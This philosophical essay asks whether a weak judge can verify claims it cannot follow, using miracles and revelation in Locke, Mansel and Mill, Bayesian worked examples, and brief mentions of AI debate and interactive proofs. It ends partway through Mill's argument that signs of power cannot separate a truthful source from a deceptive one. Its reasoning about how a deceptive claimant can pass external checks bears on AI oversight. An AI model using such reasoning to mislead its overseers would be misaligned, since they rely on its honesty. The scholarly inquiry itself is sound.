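# Can a limited judge verify claims it cannot understand by checking external evidence?

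## The question and what a judge can check

People often have to decide whether to accept a claim they cannot assess, such as a doctor's diagnosis, a forensic chemist's testimony, a prophet's revelation, or an AI system's answer on a subject it handles better than they do. They commonly examine the source rather than the claim, by asking for credentials, looking up past predictions, or counting how many other experts agree. Theologians and philosophers argued over this approach long before anyone applied it to computers, mostly in disputes about whether miracles can show that a revelation comes from God. The question is how much a judge, meaning the person or system that must decide, can learn from such checks when the claim or the grounds for it exceed the judge's understanding.

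### A claim and a sign

The Book of Exodus contains a simple case. In the Holy See's *New American Bible* (2002), God orders Moses to go to the Israelites in Egypt, and Moses objects that they may answer, "The LORD did not appear to you." The objection is fair because nobody else was there. God gives him three signs to perform. His staff turns into a serpent and back, his hand turns leprous and heals, and if neither persuades the people, water from the river will become blood on dry land. The Israelites believe after they see the signs.

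Here the Israelites are the judge and Moses is the claimant, the one who makes the claim. Each wonder is a sign, an item of evidence that a claimant offers as a credential. The serpent bears on his claim to have spoken with God only through what it suggests about Moses himself.

Judging a miracle is harder when the claimant has rivals. When Aaron, the brother of Moses, brings frogs over Egypt, Pharaoh's magicians do the same. They then try to match a plague of gnats, fail, and in the Holy See's text tell Pharaoh, "This is the finger of God," but he is unmoved. The English philosopher John Locke, in *A Discourse of Miracles*, written around 1701, used this contest to ask what an ordinary spectator could have concluded. He thought the two sides must have looked equally miraculous up to the frogs, and that if the contest had ended there, no spectator could have told which side had the truth.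 Locke's judge is a "poor brick-maker" who doesn't know which feats are beyond the power of every created being and can see only that one side did more than the other. Locke considered this enough because he assumed that God would never let an impostor display the greater power. Without that assumption, the brick-maker has learned little beyond which side can perform more feats.

### External evidence and content

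The content of a claim is what it says and the reasons that directly support it. External evidence is evidence about the claimant, or where the claim came from, that a judge can assess without understanding the content.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gives two examples in *Experts*. In the first, a stranger in the street states a sophisticated mathematical proposition. Whether a passer-by should accept it depends partly on whether the stranger is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old child, and the passer-by can find that out without doing any mathematics. In the second, a driver rests in a parked car with closed eyes while somebody nearby describes the make and colour of the passing traffic. When the driver looks up and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, the driver loses the reason to believe the descriptions without having checked any of them against the cars.

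Goldman distinguishes an expert's reasons for a conclusion (R) from a novice's reasons for thinking that the expert's reasons are good (R*). External evidence supplies R*, which a novice may have without having any of R.

The border between the two is not perfectly sharp. H. L. Mansel, the Anglican theologian who made a classic case for external evidence in 1858, conceded in *Lecture VIII* that the contents of a revelation are in one sense among its evidences. He accepted, for example, the argument that a Galilean peasant, influenced by the Judaism of his time, could hardly have devised the ethics of Christianity. This argument rests partly on biography and partly on a judgement that the ethics are remarkably good, which only somebody who has understood them can make. A workable test for mixed cases is that the judge relies on content to the extent that using the evidence requires understanding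 the claim.

### Three kinds of incomprehension

"The judge cannot assess the claim" may describe any of three situations, and they call for different remedies.

In the most severe case, the judge does not understand the statement. Goldman calls such statements "semantically esoteric" and has in mind technical vocabulary, which the judge might learn from a dictionary or a course of study. A dictionary would not help with some theological statements. Mansel imagines a reader who declines to believe that Christ is one with the Father because he "cannot conceive how this unity is possible". A judge in this position can at most accept that the sentence is true, but cannot draw consequences from it or notice that it conflicts with the judge's other beliefs.

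More often, the judge understands the claim but cannot follow the reasons for it. For example, a patient understands the claim that a drug lowers the risk of a stroke but cannot evaluate the trial's statistics.

In the mildest case, the judge could follow the reasons but lacks the time or the data. Goldman lists time, cost and ability among the limits that keep a novice from becoming an expert before the decision is due, and only a lack of ability is incomprehension in the strict sense. A juror who did not see the crime lacks data. The Israelites are mostly in the same position, since they know roughly what it would mean for God to have appeared to Moses but were not present.

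Mansel's argument concerns statements about an infinite God, which in his view no human being can fully understand. His opponents would reject a doctrine for being cruel, which requires the judge to understand at least part of what it says. Laypeople who face rival experts can usually understand the statement but not the reasons for it. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a strong prover and rejects false claims with high probability. The verifier knows exactly what the statement says but lacks the computing power to settle it alone. Experiments on debate, in which two capable systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, often deliberately limit the judge's data by withholding a text that the debaters have read. When the judge is limited only by being a weaker model, it is more likely to have trouble following the reasons. Signs can be faked in all these situations.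 The question of what a claimant's track record proves also arises in all of them, but it is most pressing where nobody can ever check the claim.

### The chain from a sign to a claim

A sign supports a claim only if four conditions hold. The sign must be what it seems, it must apply to this particular claim, the claimant must know the truth, and the claimant must be honest. These conditions are easy to confuse because a single impressive event can make a judge feel sure of all four at once.

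**Authenticity.** Locke describes spectators who watch Jesus calm a storm. One accepts it as a miracle, while another attributes it to chance or skill in reading the weather. The sceptic is convinced when he sees Jesus walk on the sea, but a third spectator attributes that to the help of a spirit. They all saw the same events but disagree about the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Miracles* reports that the nineteenth-century writer Baden Powell also separated the event from its cause. He held that witnesses can testify that an extraordinary thing happened, but the claim that God caused it is an opinion that needs another kind of support.

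A judge who only hears about a sign must also assess the witness who reports it, because the witness is making a claim too. David Hume wrote that if someone told him of a dead man restored to life, he would ask whether it was more probable that this person "should either deceive or be deceived" than that the event had happened. The witness can fail in honesty or in knowledge, just as the original claimant can.

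On Locke's account, miracles count in favour of a revelation only if they are "wrought to witness" the mission of the person who delivers it. Other miracles, "how many or great soever", are irrelevant to the revelation. Samuel Clarke, a theologian of the same period, included this requirement in his definition of a miracle, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He said that a miracle must serve as evidence for a particular doctrine or for the authority of a particular person. A miracle that supports a doctrine is evidence for one claim, but one that supports a person's authority appears to cover whatever that person goes on to say, so the judge has to decide where the authority stops. For example, a medical degree is a good reason to take a doctor's advice about tablets, but a poor reason to take their advice about shares.

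**Knowledge.** The man in the blindfold fails here, however sincere he is. Goldman notes that a listener can check this link for an ordinary eyewitness by asking whether the witness was at the scene and how good the witness's eyesight is. It is less obvious what the equivalent check would be for a prophet.

**Honesty.** A claimant may know the truth and say something else. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that dishonesty is a separate risk from incompetence, and a larger one, because other people are mistaken no more often than we are, but in many situations misleading us serves their interests best. This is plausible for everyday talk among equals. It is less helpful when a claimant reports on matters beyond the judge's reach, because the judge has no experience of how often such claimants are mistaken.

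The links multiply. The probability that all four hold is

P(authentic) × P(attached, if authentic) × P(knows, if both hold) × P(honest, if all three hold).

If each factor is 0.9, the product is about 0.66. The links need not be independent, because each factor is conditional on the earlier ones. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so if the claimant is only 50% likely to be honest, the chain is at most 0.5 even when the sign is certainly authentic. To be 90% sure of the whole chain, a judge would need to be about 97.4% sure of each link.

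A claim can be true even if the chain is broken, because liars sometimes tell the truth and ignorant people sometimes guess correctly. The probability that the claim is true is therefore at least 0.66, and how far it exceeds that depends on how likely the claim would be if the chain had failed. For a yes-or-no question on which the judge would then be evenly divided, the total is about 0.83. For a claim that would then have a probability of 1%, the total is barely above 0.66. People usually demand signs for strange claims of this second kind.

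### How far a sign should move the judge

The chain shows where support can fail. Bayes' rule shows how much a given sign should change the judge's mind. Its odds form is the convenient one here:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. With G for "the claimant is genuine" and S for "the claimant produces the sign", the rule reads

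P(G | S) / P(not-G | S) = [P(G) / P(not-G)] × [P(S | G) / P(S | not-G)].

A claimant is genuine if they have the source of knowledge they claim to have. Suppose that only 1% of claimants are genuine, so the prior odds are 1 to 99, and that 90% of genuine claimants and 1% of impostors can produce the sign. The likelihood ratio is then 90, and a claimant who produces the sign has odds of 90 to 99 of being genuine, or a probability of about 48%. If half of the impostors can produce the sign, the ratio falls to 1.8 and the probability is only about 1.8%.

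| | 1% of impostors can produce the sign | 50% of impostors can produce the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine claimants who show it (of 100) | 90 | 90 |
| Impostors who show it (of 9,900) | 99 | 4,950 |
| Likelihood ratio | 90 | 1.8 |
| Probability that a claimant who shows it is genuine | about 48% | about 1.8% |

The result depends almost entirely on how often impostors can produce the sign, which Locke's brick-maker cannot know. If every genuine claimant could produce it, instead of nine in ten, the 48% would rise only to 50%. Disputes over whether a miracle occurred are similar. Both sides often agree that the evidence is what one would expect if the miracle happened, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the dispute is about the prior probability and how likely the same evidence would be if no miracle had happened.

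A claimant can try to make up the difference by adding signs. If a second sign is as strong as the first and independent of it, the judge multiplies the odds by 90 again and arrives at a probability of nearly 99%. But if all 99 impostors who managed the first trick can also manage the second, the second sign doesn't help the judge tell them from genuine claimants. Locke held that two supernatural operations show more power than one, and three more than two, but a further sign raises the judge's probability only if it is harder for an impostor who has already produced the earlier ones than for a genuine claimant. The gnats were such a sign, because the magicians who had matched the frogs could not match them.

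Even if the claimant is genuine, the chain holds only if the sign attaches to the statement in question and the claimant reports it honestly. If the chance that the claimant is genuine is 48%, and each of the other two conditions has a 90% chance of being met, the chain has about a 39% chance of holding.

### Four positions

There are four main views of what a limited judge should do. The first, Mansel's, is that the judge should use reason to examine a revelation's external credentials and should not make their own view of its doctrines the criterion. The second allows a content test, in which the judge rejects or supports a claim because of what it says. The third, Goldman's, is to assess the expert indirectly, using whatever a novice can learn about rival claimants while remaining a novice. The fourth is to use a procedure, such as an interactive proof or a debate, whose rules make a false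 claim likely to be exposed even when the judge could not have found the error alone.

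## The case for judging the evidence and not the content

Mansel taught philosophy at Oxford. In 1858 he gave the Bampton Lectures, a series of sermons before the university, on how far people can reason about God. Neufeld (2015), in *Scripture, Skepticism and the Character of God*, reports that the lectures went through five editions and that John Stuart Mill, Herbert Spencer and John Henry Newman, among others, responded to them.

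In the last lecture, Mansel discussed what reason may properly do when somebody claims to bring a revelation. A generation earlier, William Paley and his followers had rested Christianity mainly on historical evidence. Mansel thought his contemporaries had overcorrected by claiming that history had nothing to do with religion and that the doctrine must prove the miracles. He wanted external evidence to count again, though not as the only evidence.

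### Mansel's argument

The main argument of *Lecture VIII* runs as follows.

1. A complete criticism of a revelation requires certain knowledge of what God means to achieve by it and of the best means to that end.
2. Only somebody with an exact knowledge of God's whole nature, which Mansel calls a "Philosophy of the Infinite", could know this.
3. The laws of human thought put such a philosophy out of reach.
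4. So nobody can adequately test a supposed revelation by philosophical criticism of its contents.
5. Reason still has a proper use in religion, because Jesus and the apostles appealed to it in proof of their mission.
6. So the proper object of reason is the evidences of a revelation.

Mansel used the earlier lectures to argue that finite minds cannot have a philosophy of the infinite. The Spectator's November 1858 review, *The Reverend H. L. Mansel's Bampton Lectures*, presents one of his arguments at length. Philosophers describe God as a cause, as absolute and as infinite. But a cause exists only in relation to its effect, while something absolute can exist outside all relations. If God first existed alone and later became a cause, then the infinite became something it was not before, so it must have had a limit to pass beyond. Mansel took such contradictions as a sign that the human mind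 cannot conceive of such a being at all.

Even if he was right about this, the argument does not fully support its conclusion. Its opening premises concern *complete* criticism and *certain* knowledge of God's purposes, and a critic needs neither to say that one doctrine is probably false. The Spectator's reviewer made this objection by pointing out that nobody can grasp the whole range of numbers, but almost anybody can tell that odd is not even and that two and three do not make four. The reviewer added that Mansel would admit the point in words but had not allowed enough for it.

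A weaker conclusion holds despite the objection, namely that a judge with partial knowledge should not treat content alone as decisive. Most of Mansel's later claims require only this weaker conclusion.

### Verifying and discovering

Mansel's other argument does not depend on the nature of the infinite. He considers the case most favourable to content, in which a doctrine looks true and good, and he denies that this could ever be enough to prove that the doctrine came from God. His reasoning is a dilemma:

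- If human reason can verify the doctrine, human reason may also have been able to discover it. Its truth is then no proof of a divine origin.
- If the doctrine lies beyond human reason, people can accept it only on the authority of the teacher who proclaims it. External evidence of a superhuman mission must then guarantee that authority.

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke had used a similar dilemma against people who claimed that an inner light showed them truths from God. If they know a proposition is true because it is self-evident or they can prove it, they know it as anybody else might and have no reason to call it a revelation. If they believe it because God revealed it, they have to explain how they know he did.

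Mansel's version assumes that whoever can verify a truth could also discover it. He first says only that reason which can verify "may also be competent to discover", but then claims that the wisdom which judges a doctrine "must itself be presumed to have an equal power of discerning the truth". The stronger claim does not hold in general, because checking an answer can take far less ability than finding it.

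How much this damages the dilemma depends on what the judge wants to know. If the judge only wants to know whether the doctrine is true, verifying it answers the question, whoever thought of it. But the judge may want to know whether the teacher has access to a superhuman source. If people could check a doctrine that no human being could have found, its content would be good evidence of where it came from. Mansel needs the stronger premise to exclude this possibility. His own argument about the Galilean peasant comes close to it, although he says that the argument's force depends mainly on external facts about the man and his surroundings.

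### What Mansel concedes

Mansel holds that a religion's content supplies one probable presumption among many. Others come from the circumstances in which the religion first appeared, its later history, and its effects on people. He thinks the judge should weigh them all together. He objects to using content as a "single and a certain criterion" that would entitle a critic to reject a religion without looking at anything else.

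Mansel's long list of relevant evidence includes the authenticity of the documents, the good faith of the writers, the testimony for miracles and prophecies, the sufferings of the first believers, and whether human means could explain the spread of the religion. It also includes the character of Jesus and the power of Christianity to console people, which a judge can hardly assess without knowing something of what Christianity teaches. Mansel allows this because he distinguishes between comparing a doctrine with the supposed nature of God, which he thinks nobody knows well enough, and comparing it with the needs and circumstances of human beings.

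The Spectator's reviewer doubted that the second comparison was any easier, because if we cannot comprehend our own nature, we cannot work out by argument what suits it. This seems too strong, since a patient can tell that a treatment relieves pain without a theory of the body.

Content can also count against a claim. Mansel accepts that a genuine revelation cannot contain anything really unwise or unrighteous, and that a religion's content may sometimes prove that it did not come from God. But he cautions that human judgements on these matters are fallible. The stronger the other evidence for the religion, he says, the more likely it is that a judge who finds a doctrine unworthy of God is mistaken.

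Mansel allows moral criticism the most scope when it concerns human conduct. A judge may condemn a religion for habitual "licentious or inhuman rites", because such rites corrupt the people who practise them. He is much more lenient towards single acts that scripture describes as God's commands but does not hold up for imitation. He compares these acts to miracles, in which God suspends a law of nature for a special purpose. Here, he says, God suspends a rule of human morality.

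Mansel quotes the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler on the limits of such suspensions. Butler held that a divine command could make it just to take somebody's life or property, since people have both only by God's grant, but that no command could make it right to act from treachery, ingratitude or cruelty. The judge can therefore use content as a firm test of principles but only a weak test of individual acts. An impostor who wanted a crime committed would need to ask for only one act, and Butler admitted that "wicked designing men" could pervert such precepts.

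### Do outweighed objections become worthless?

So far Mansel's judge resembles an ordinary person weighing probabilities, but Mansel says the image of a balance fits only while the judge is undecided. A weight in a scale keeps its full value even when there is a heavier one on the other side, whereas he thinks objections to a religion become "absolutely worthless" once the judge is convinced that superior evidence proves the religion true.

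Part of this is correct. Suppose somebody adds up a column of figures and gets 412, while a reliable calculator gives 421. If the calculator is right, 412 is wrong, not a small truth outweighed by a larger one. Mansel makes the same point about doctrines. If the religion is genuine and a genuine revelation contains nothing unrighteous, a doctrine that seems unrighteous is not actually unrighteous. The believer cannot treat it as a real fault that greater merits make up for. Mill famously replied that he would not call a being good in a sense different from the one he applied to other people.

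But the judge cannot be certain that the religion is genuine, just as the person with the column of figures cannot be certain that the calculator works, so the disagreement still bears on how far to trust the source. Suppose that the external evidence gives a 99% probability that a religion is genuine, or odds of 99 to 1, and the judge then finds a doctrine that seems cruel. Human judgement is fallible, so a genuine revelation might also contain such a doctrine. If the probability of that is, say, 20% for a genuine revelation and 60% for a human invention, the likelihood ratio is one third and the odds fall to 33 to 1. Each further independent objection of the same strength divides the odds by three again.

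| Objections met | Probability that the religion is genuine, if objections keep their weight | Probability, if the judge discards each objection once it is outweighed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 97% | 99% |
| 2 | 92% | 99% |
| 3 | 79% | 99% |
| 4 | 55% | 99% |
| 5 | 29% | 99% |

The external evidence outweighs up to four of these objections, but not all five. A judge who hears all five before reaching a verdict will reject the religion, while one who accepts it early and then discards each objection as it arrives will never notice that together they outweigh the evidence. Mansel's rule therefore makes the verdict depend on the order in which the judge meets the evidence, which has nothing to do with whether the religion is true.

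Mansel could answer that the judge should weigh everything before deciding, and he does ask readers to fully consider all the relevant questions. This helps only if no new objection can turn up later. It would be safer for the judge to keep two records. In one, the judge provisionally accepts the doctrine and treats the objection as mistaken. In the other, the judge tracks the source's reliability and still counts the objection against it.

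Mansel also holds that an objection which "really proves anything proves everything". Because he thinks Christ claimed divine authority for all of his teaching, he concludes that if one part is not from God, all of it is merely human. A believer therefore may not keep the attractive parts and drop the rest. The judge cannot pick and choose among doctrines either, but if the judge could show that a single doctrine was false, the entire claim would fail, however good the external evidence had looked.

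He also argues that once a judge admits one miracle in the Gospels, the others need no more evidence than ordinary historical events, because the only improbable thing was that God would work miracles at all. Admitting one miracle should make a judge more open to others in the same history, but it does not make them as probable as ordinary events, because people may add invented miracles to the story of a real one.

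### Locke on reason and revelation

Locke had reached a similar position more than 150 years earlier, and he explained more clearly when revelation can and cannot overrule the judge. In the *Essay*, he sorts propositions into three groups. Reason can establish some, such as the existence of one God. Others, such as the existence of more than one God, contradict what we clearly know. The rest, such as the resurrection of the dead, are "above reason", which means that we cannot derive their truth or probability from our natural faculties.

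Faith, as Locke defines it, is assent to a proposition "upon the credit of the proposer, as coming from God". Whatever God reveals is certainly true, but reason must judge whether God revealed it and what the words mean. Two rules follow for cases of conflict:

- A supposed revelation can never overrule certain knowledge. Locke's example is the claim that one body is in two distant places at once. We can never be as sure that God said this, or that we have understood him correctly, as we are that it is false.
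- An evident revelation does overrule a merely probable conjecture, because it comes from somebody who cannot err and will not deceive.

A judge can therefore be no more confident in a revealed doctrine than in the claim that God revealed it. Locke illustrates this with the biblical flood. Noah saw the flood, but someone who reads about it is sure only that a book contains the story, less sure that Moses wrote the book, and even less sure that the book is a revelation.

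It is less clear how Locke wanted people to handle doctrines that are improbable but not certainly false. Rockwood, in *Locke on Reason, Revelation, and Miracles*, imagines a woman who has fairly good evidence that God revealed a future resurrection, but whose experience and knowledge of science are evidence against one. On Rockwood's reading, she should believe whichever side has the better evidence. Weinberg, in *Locke's Natural and Religious Epistemology*, argues instead that for doctrines above reason the only relevant evidence concerns whether God revealed them, so a resurrection's being contrary to ordinary experience should not weaken assent.

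Probability theory supports Rockwood wherever direct evidence exists. If every statement God reveals is true, then evidence against a statement is also evidence that God did not reveal it. For example, if the evidence about the source gives an 80% chance that God revealed a statement, and the statement has a 50% chance of being true if he did not, then its overall chance of being true is 90%. If the judge then finds direct evidence that is ten times as probable if the statement is false as if it is true, the chance that the statement is true falls to about 47%. The chance that God revealed it also falls, to about 42%, so the judge has learned about the source by examining the content.

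Weinberg's reading can still hold in a special case. Our experience that the dead stay dead may be what we would expect whether or not God will raise them at the last day. If so, that experience has a likelihood ratio of one and does not change the probability of the doctrine.

### Why the sign must be external

Locke was just as concerned with people who believed in their own inspiration. His chapter on "enthusiasm" in the *Essay* is about claims to revelation that rest on inner conviction. He accuses the people who make them of arguing in a circle, because they believe a thing because it is a revelation, and think it a revelation because they firmly believe it. Holding a belief firmly doesn't show that it is true, since "crooked things may be as stiff and inflexible as straight". St Paul, for example, was sincerely convinced that he was right when he persecuted the Christians.

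A sign outside the conviction itself would break the circle. Locke points out that even the prophets wanted one. Moses had seen a bush burn without being consumed and had heard a voice from it, but he did not think this was enough until God turned his staff into a serpent. Gideon also asked for a sign when an angel sent him to fight the Midianites. Locke adds that the judge should not reject a doctrine merely because reason could not have established it, but should use reason to find out whether it came from God.

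### The sign that shows greater power

In *A Discourse of Miracles*, Locke suggests that a miracle could be such a mark. He defines a miracle as an event that a spectator can perceive but not comprehend, thinks contrary to the course of nature, and takes to be divine. Locke admits that the same event may therefore be a miracle to one person and not to another. He answers that any definition will have this result, because people can judge what exceeds the laws of nature only by what they know of those laws.

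Locke was responding to an essay by William Fleetwood, who had defined a miracle as something only God could do. Locke thought nobody could apply this definition, because the learned know no better than a brick-maker what good and bad angels can do. He compared anyone who claims such knowledge to "a man in the dark" who makes claims about things he cannot see. A definition for philosophers would also be useless to most believers, who were not philosophers.

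Locke's greater-power rule is meant to show that an event really came from God, which a definition that depends on the spectator cannot do. When two people claim opposing missions from heaven, the judge should believe the one whose signs show more power. Locke says the magicians' opposition left Moses's mission more firmly established than if nobody had challenged him. Without a rival, a sign stands until somebody produces a greater one against it.

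Acceptance is therefore provisional. Weinberg suspects that Locke would have to accept a new messiah who performed far more powerful miracles than those in the New Testament, even where his teaching departed from it. The new teaching would still have to agree with natural theology, which is what reason can establish about God without revelation.

The rule requires no learning, and Locke thought this its great advantage. It does require several assumptions:

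1. There is one God, and no other being can match his power. Locke says that miracles have no place as credentials without this.
2. God wants people to be able to recognise a revelation and uses signs for that purpose.
3. God would not let an impostor win the contest.
4. God would not leave an impostor's signs unanswered when no genuine messenger is present. Otherwise two impostors could compete, and one of them would win.
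5. Spectators can tell which of two signs shows more power.
6. God does not deceive people.
7. Those who were not present have an accurate report, since Locke says that somebody who believes the history of a miracle "puts himself in the place of a spectator".

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that God would not let an impostor win. Under that assumption, an impostor has no chance of showing the greater power, so winning the contest is conclusive evidence that a claimant is genuine. If an impostor instead had a 5% chance of winning, the likelihood ratio would be only 20, even if genuine messengers always won. A claimant who began with a 1% chance of being genuine would then end with about 17%.

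Locke thought he could defend these assumptions without relying on revelation. In Rockwood's reconstruction, natural theology shows that God exists and cares how people behave. Few people could work out their moral duties by philosophy, and God also wants them to know what salvation requires, so he has a motive for revealing these things and for confirming the revelation with miracles. Rockwood uses this to answer the objection that Locke argues in a circle, from Christianity to miracles and back. On his account, Locke argues from natural theology to the testimony for miracles, and then to Christianity.

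This defence clears Locke of circularity, but Mansel cannot easily use it. It depends on knowing what God wants and how he would pursue it, and Mansel's main argument is that critics lack this kind of knowledge. If people know too little of God's purposes to say that he would never reveal a certain doctrine, they also seem to know too little to say that he would never let an impostor outdo his messenger. Mansel does allow some inference from human morality to God's, while warning that the analogy is imperfect. That may be enough to treat a miracle as evidence, but then someone who objects to a doctrine must be able to use the same inference.

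### Locke's own content test

Locke avoids part of this difficulty by examining content before he counts any signs. He says no mission can be divine if it dishonours the one true God or conflicts with natural religion and the rules of morality. He argues that God gave people the faculty of reason to discover these truths, and that a revelation against them would destroy the faculty people need to tell revelation from imposture. He also rules out missions about trivial matters or things people could find out for themselves.

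Locke is therefore stricter than Mansel about morality. Mansel holds that an immoral doctrine is usually a presumption against a religion, which other evidence may outweigh, while Locke holds that it disqualifies the messenger, however impressive the signs.

Weinberg raises the hard case of God's command to Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, which Locke does not seem to discuss directly. Weinberg suggests that an earlier miracle might have justified Abraham's trust, since God had promised him descendants and his wife Sarah had borne Isaac long past the usual age. But if a sign can justify obeying such a command, the moral test no longer disqualifies anybody, and Locke's position becomes something like Mansel's suspended rules.

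### Accepting what one could not have worked out

Despite these problems, Mansel and Locke explain how a judge can reasonably accept a claim that the judge could never have reached alone, which a pure content test cannot explain. In Rockwood's everyday example, Sophia tells Daniel over the telephone that the cat is on the mat. Daniel cannot see the cat or the mat, so he has no direct evidence, but if he has good reason to think Sophia is reliable, he has good reason to believe her.

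This reasoning holds whether or not Daniel could have found out for himself. If he starts out thinking the cat is equally likely to be there or not, and Sophia would say it is there 95% of the time when it is and 5% of the time when it is not, he should be 95% confident that it is there once she says so. He should be just as confident if she reports a mathematical result he cannot follow, provided he has equally good grounds for the same figures. A judge who rejected every claim that was too hard to derive would reject such claims from reliable and unreliable sources alike.

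The judge may still understand very little of what they accept. Locke imagines that God shows somebody a species of creature on Jupiter or Saturn that has six senses. That person could tell others that the creatures exist. But words can only call up ideas that the listeners already have, so the person could no more convey the sixth sense than explain colour to somebody born blind. Listeners with good evidence that the report came from God could reasonably believe in the creatures without having any idea what the sixth sense was like.

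## The case that content and honesty must still be judged

Someone who believes in Locke's six-sensed creatures because of a sign also assumes that nothing they already know rules the report out and that God is not deceiving them. Even a perfect sign proves neither assumption. Critics of external evidence have therefore argued that the judge must also examine the message or find out whether the messenger is honest.

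### Tests that can only reject a claim

In Deuteronomy 13, Moses tells the Israelites that if a prophet urges them to serve other gods, they must refuse to listen, even if a wonder he foretold has happened, because God is testing whether they love him. They must also put the prophet to death.

Moses accepts that the wonder happened, without calling it a trick or a coincidence, and tells the people to decide by the message. They need hardly any theology for this. They only have to notice that the prophet is recommending a different god from the one who brought them out of Egypt, which Locke's brick-maker could do.

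The passage is a problem for Locke's rule. He assumed that God would not leave an impostor's signs unanswered, but here God lets a false prophet's sign come true for his own purpose. Locke could answer that the signs in Egypt were greater and still outweigh the new one. That would satisfy an Israelite, but someone who had never accepted the signs in Egypt would have no reason to prefer them.

Moses's test therefore works only for a judge who already has the right religion. In *Deliverance from Error* (early twelfth century, translated 1980), the Muslim theologian al-Ghazālī recalls noticing in his youth that the children of Christians, Jews and Muslims grew up in their parents' religions. If they all rejected every prophet who contradicted what their parents taught them, the rule would preserve mistaken beliefs as well as correct ones.

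Al-Ghazālī sought knowledge so certain that even a miracle could not make him doubt it. His example is that ten is more than three. If a man denied this and turned a stick into a snake in front of him to prove it, al-Ghazālī says he would wonder how the man had done it but would not doubt what he knew about numbers. The feat, which is much like the one Moses performed with his staff, may be good evidence of unusual power, but it is not evidence about arithmetic.

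When al-Ghazālī examined his beliefs, only sense perception and self-evident truths seemed certain, and he soon came to doubt these too. A shadow looks still but has moved an hour later, and a star looks the size of a coin although geometry proves it is larger than the earth. He thought that if reason could correct the senses, some higher faculty might correct reason. He could not refute this thought and remained a sceptic for nearly two months. He says he recovered through a light that God cast into his breast, not through any proof.

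His test is therefore reliable for only a small number of claims, and prophets rarely make claims that contradict arithmetic. When the judge's belief is only probable, a sign may reasonably weaken it. For example, someone who sees a stick turn into a snake should be less sure than before that this never happens.

Immanuel Kant extended this kind of test to morality. In *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), he argued that even if God really spoke to someone, that person could never know it was God, because human senses cannot recognise an infinite being. But a person could sometimes know that a voice was not God's. If it commands something contrary to the moral law, he wrote, the listener must treat it as an illusion, however majestic it seems. Kant thought Abraham should have answered the voice that told him to sacrifice Isaac by saying he was certain he ought not to kill his son, but could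 never be certain that the voice was God's.

On Kant's view, no earlier miracle could have justified Abraham's obedience, because no miracle could make him surer of the voice than of the moral law. Mansel, who thought God could suspend a moral rule for a single act, would have disagreed. Kant has the better case when the command is to kill a child. His test is less useful when the command is to fight a war or give up an inheritance, because people who agree about murder often disagree about those.

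Moses, al-Ghazālī and Kant each give the judge a reason to reject a claim but no reason to accept one. A prophet who recommends the right God may have made up his message, and a voice that commands kindness may come from the listener's own imagination. An impostor can pass any of these tests by avoiding what it forbids. Suppose every genuine messenger passes a test and 90% of impostors do too. Anyone who fails is certainly an impostor, but passing raises the chance of being genuine only from, say, 1% to about 1.1%. If all impostors know about the test and take care to pass it, passing doesn't raise that chance at all.

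The tests can still limit the harm an impostor does. Someone who applies Kant's test strictly will not commit murder for a false prophet, but may still give him their savings.

### Maurice on the works of Jesus

In *What is Revelation?* (1859), a long reply to Mansel's lectures, the theologian Frederick Denison Maurice objected to making people study the evidences for the Bible before they could rely on its contents. He thought that readers had come to trust the Bible because of what it taught them about God and because it had changed their lives, and that arguments over who wrote which document had never had that effect. He feared that a faith resting on such arguments would collapse if a scholar settled one of them the wrong way.

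He also doubted that believers weighed the evidence as fairly as they claimed. Students learned Paley's arguments by heart, he wrote, while their teachers told them which conclusion they had to reach and warned them against meddling with the other side. This is a good criticism of how people often use external evidence. A student taught this way would come away with an impressive case whether or not the religion was true, so the student's having an impressive case is very weak evidence that it is true.

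Maurice's alternative is harder for an outsider to use, because devout readers of other scriptures also say that their books have changed their lives. But he also held that each of the works of Jesus bore witness "by its character" to the Father who had sent him, and this bears directly on honesty. If he was right, healing a sick man is better evidence than an equally difficult feat that helps nobody, because it suggests something about the sender's character as well as his power. A judge can use this evidence only if God's goodness is recognisably similar to human goodness.

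### Mill's objection

John Stuart Mill, the leading British empiricist of the period, centred his attack on that condition. His 1865 book was mainly about the Scottish philosopher Sir William Hamilton, Mansel's teacher, but its seventh chapter deals with Mansel's lectures. Ryan (1979), in *Mill on Hamilton's Philosophy*, quotes Mill's later explanation that he thought Mansel's view of religion "profoundly immoral". Mill thought it made people worship a being whose moral attributes were unknowable and might be very different from the human qualities with the same names.

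Mill's refusal to worship such a being is the best-known part of the chapter. It concerns what people owe to God, and someone could accept it while still believing everything in the Bible. Mill also makes an argument about evidence.

1. People learn what "good" and "truthful" mean from human conduct.
2. A quality does not turn into a different quality when it becomes infinite.
3. If God's goodness may nevertheless differ in kind from human goodness, then calling God good gives us no idea of what he will do. It comes close to admitting that he may not be good.
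4. Truthfulness is one of the qualities that make up goodness, so we have no ground for expecting God to be truthful.
5. Therefore, even if external evidence proved that a message came from God, we would still have no reason to believe the message.

Mill prepares the second step several chapters earlier in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy*. He argues that the word "infinite" is meaningless until somebody says what is infinite. Infinite space is still space, and we understand it well enough as space greater than any finite amount. Similarly, a being can be absolutely good or absolutely wise, but a being who was simply "the Absolute" would have to be both absolutely good and absolutely bad. Mansel had inferred from such contradictions that the human mind cannot conceive of God, but Mill concluded that they came from an empty abstraction and had nothing to do with a being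 of infinite goodness.

Mill accepts all of Mansel's external evidence for the sake of argument, including every miracle, and then asks why anyone should believe what whoever performed the miracles says.

An example shows why stronger signs would not help. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 1% chance that a powerful, truthful being sent the messenger, a 1% chance that a powerful, deceptive being did, and a 98% chance that the messenger is an ordinary impostor. Either powerful being would produce the sign 90% of the time.

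| Who is behind the message | Before the sign | After a sign that 1% of impostors can produce | After a sign that no impostor can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A powerful, truthful being | 1% | about 32% | 50% |
| A powerful, deceptive being | 1% | about 32% | 50% |
| An ordinary impostor | 98% | about 35% | 0% |

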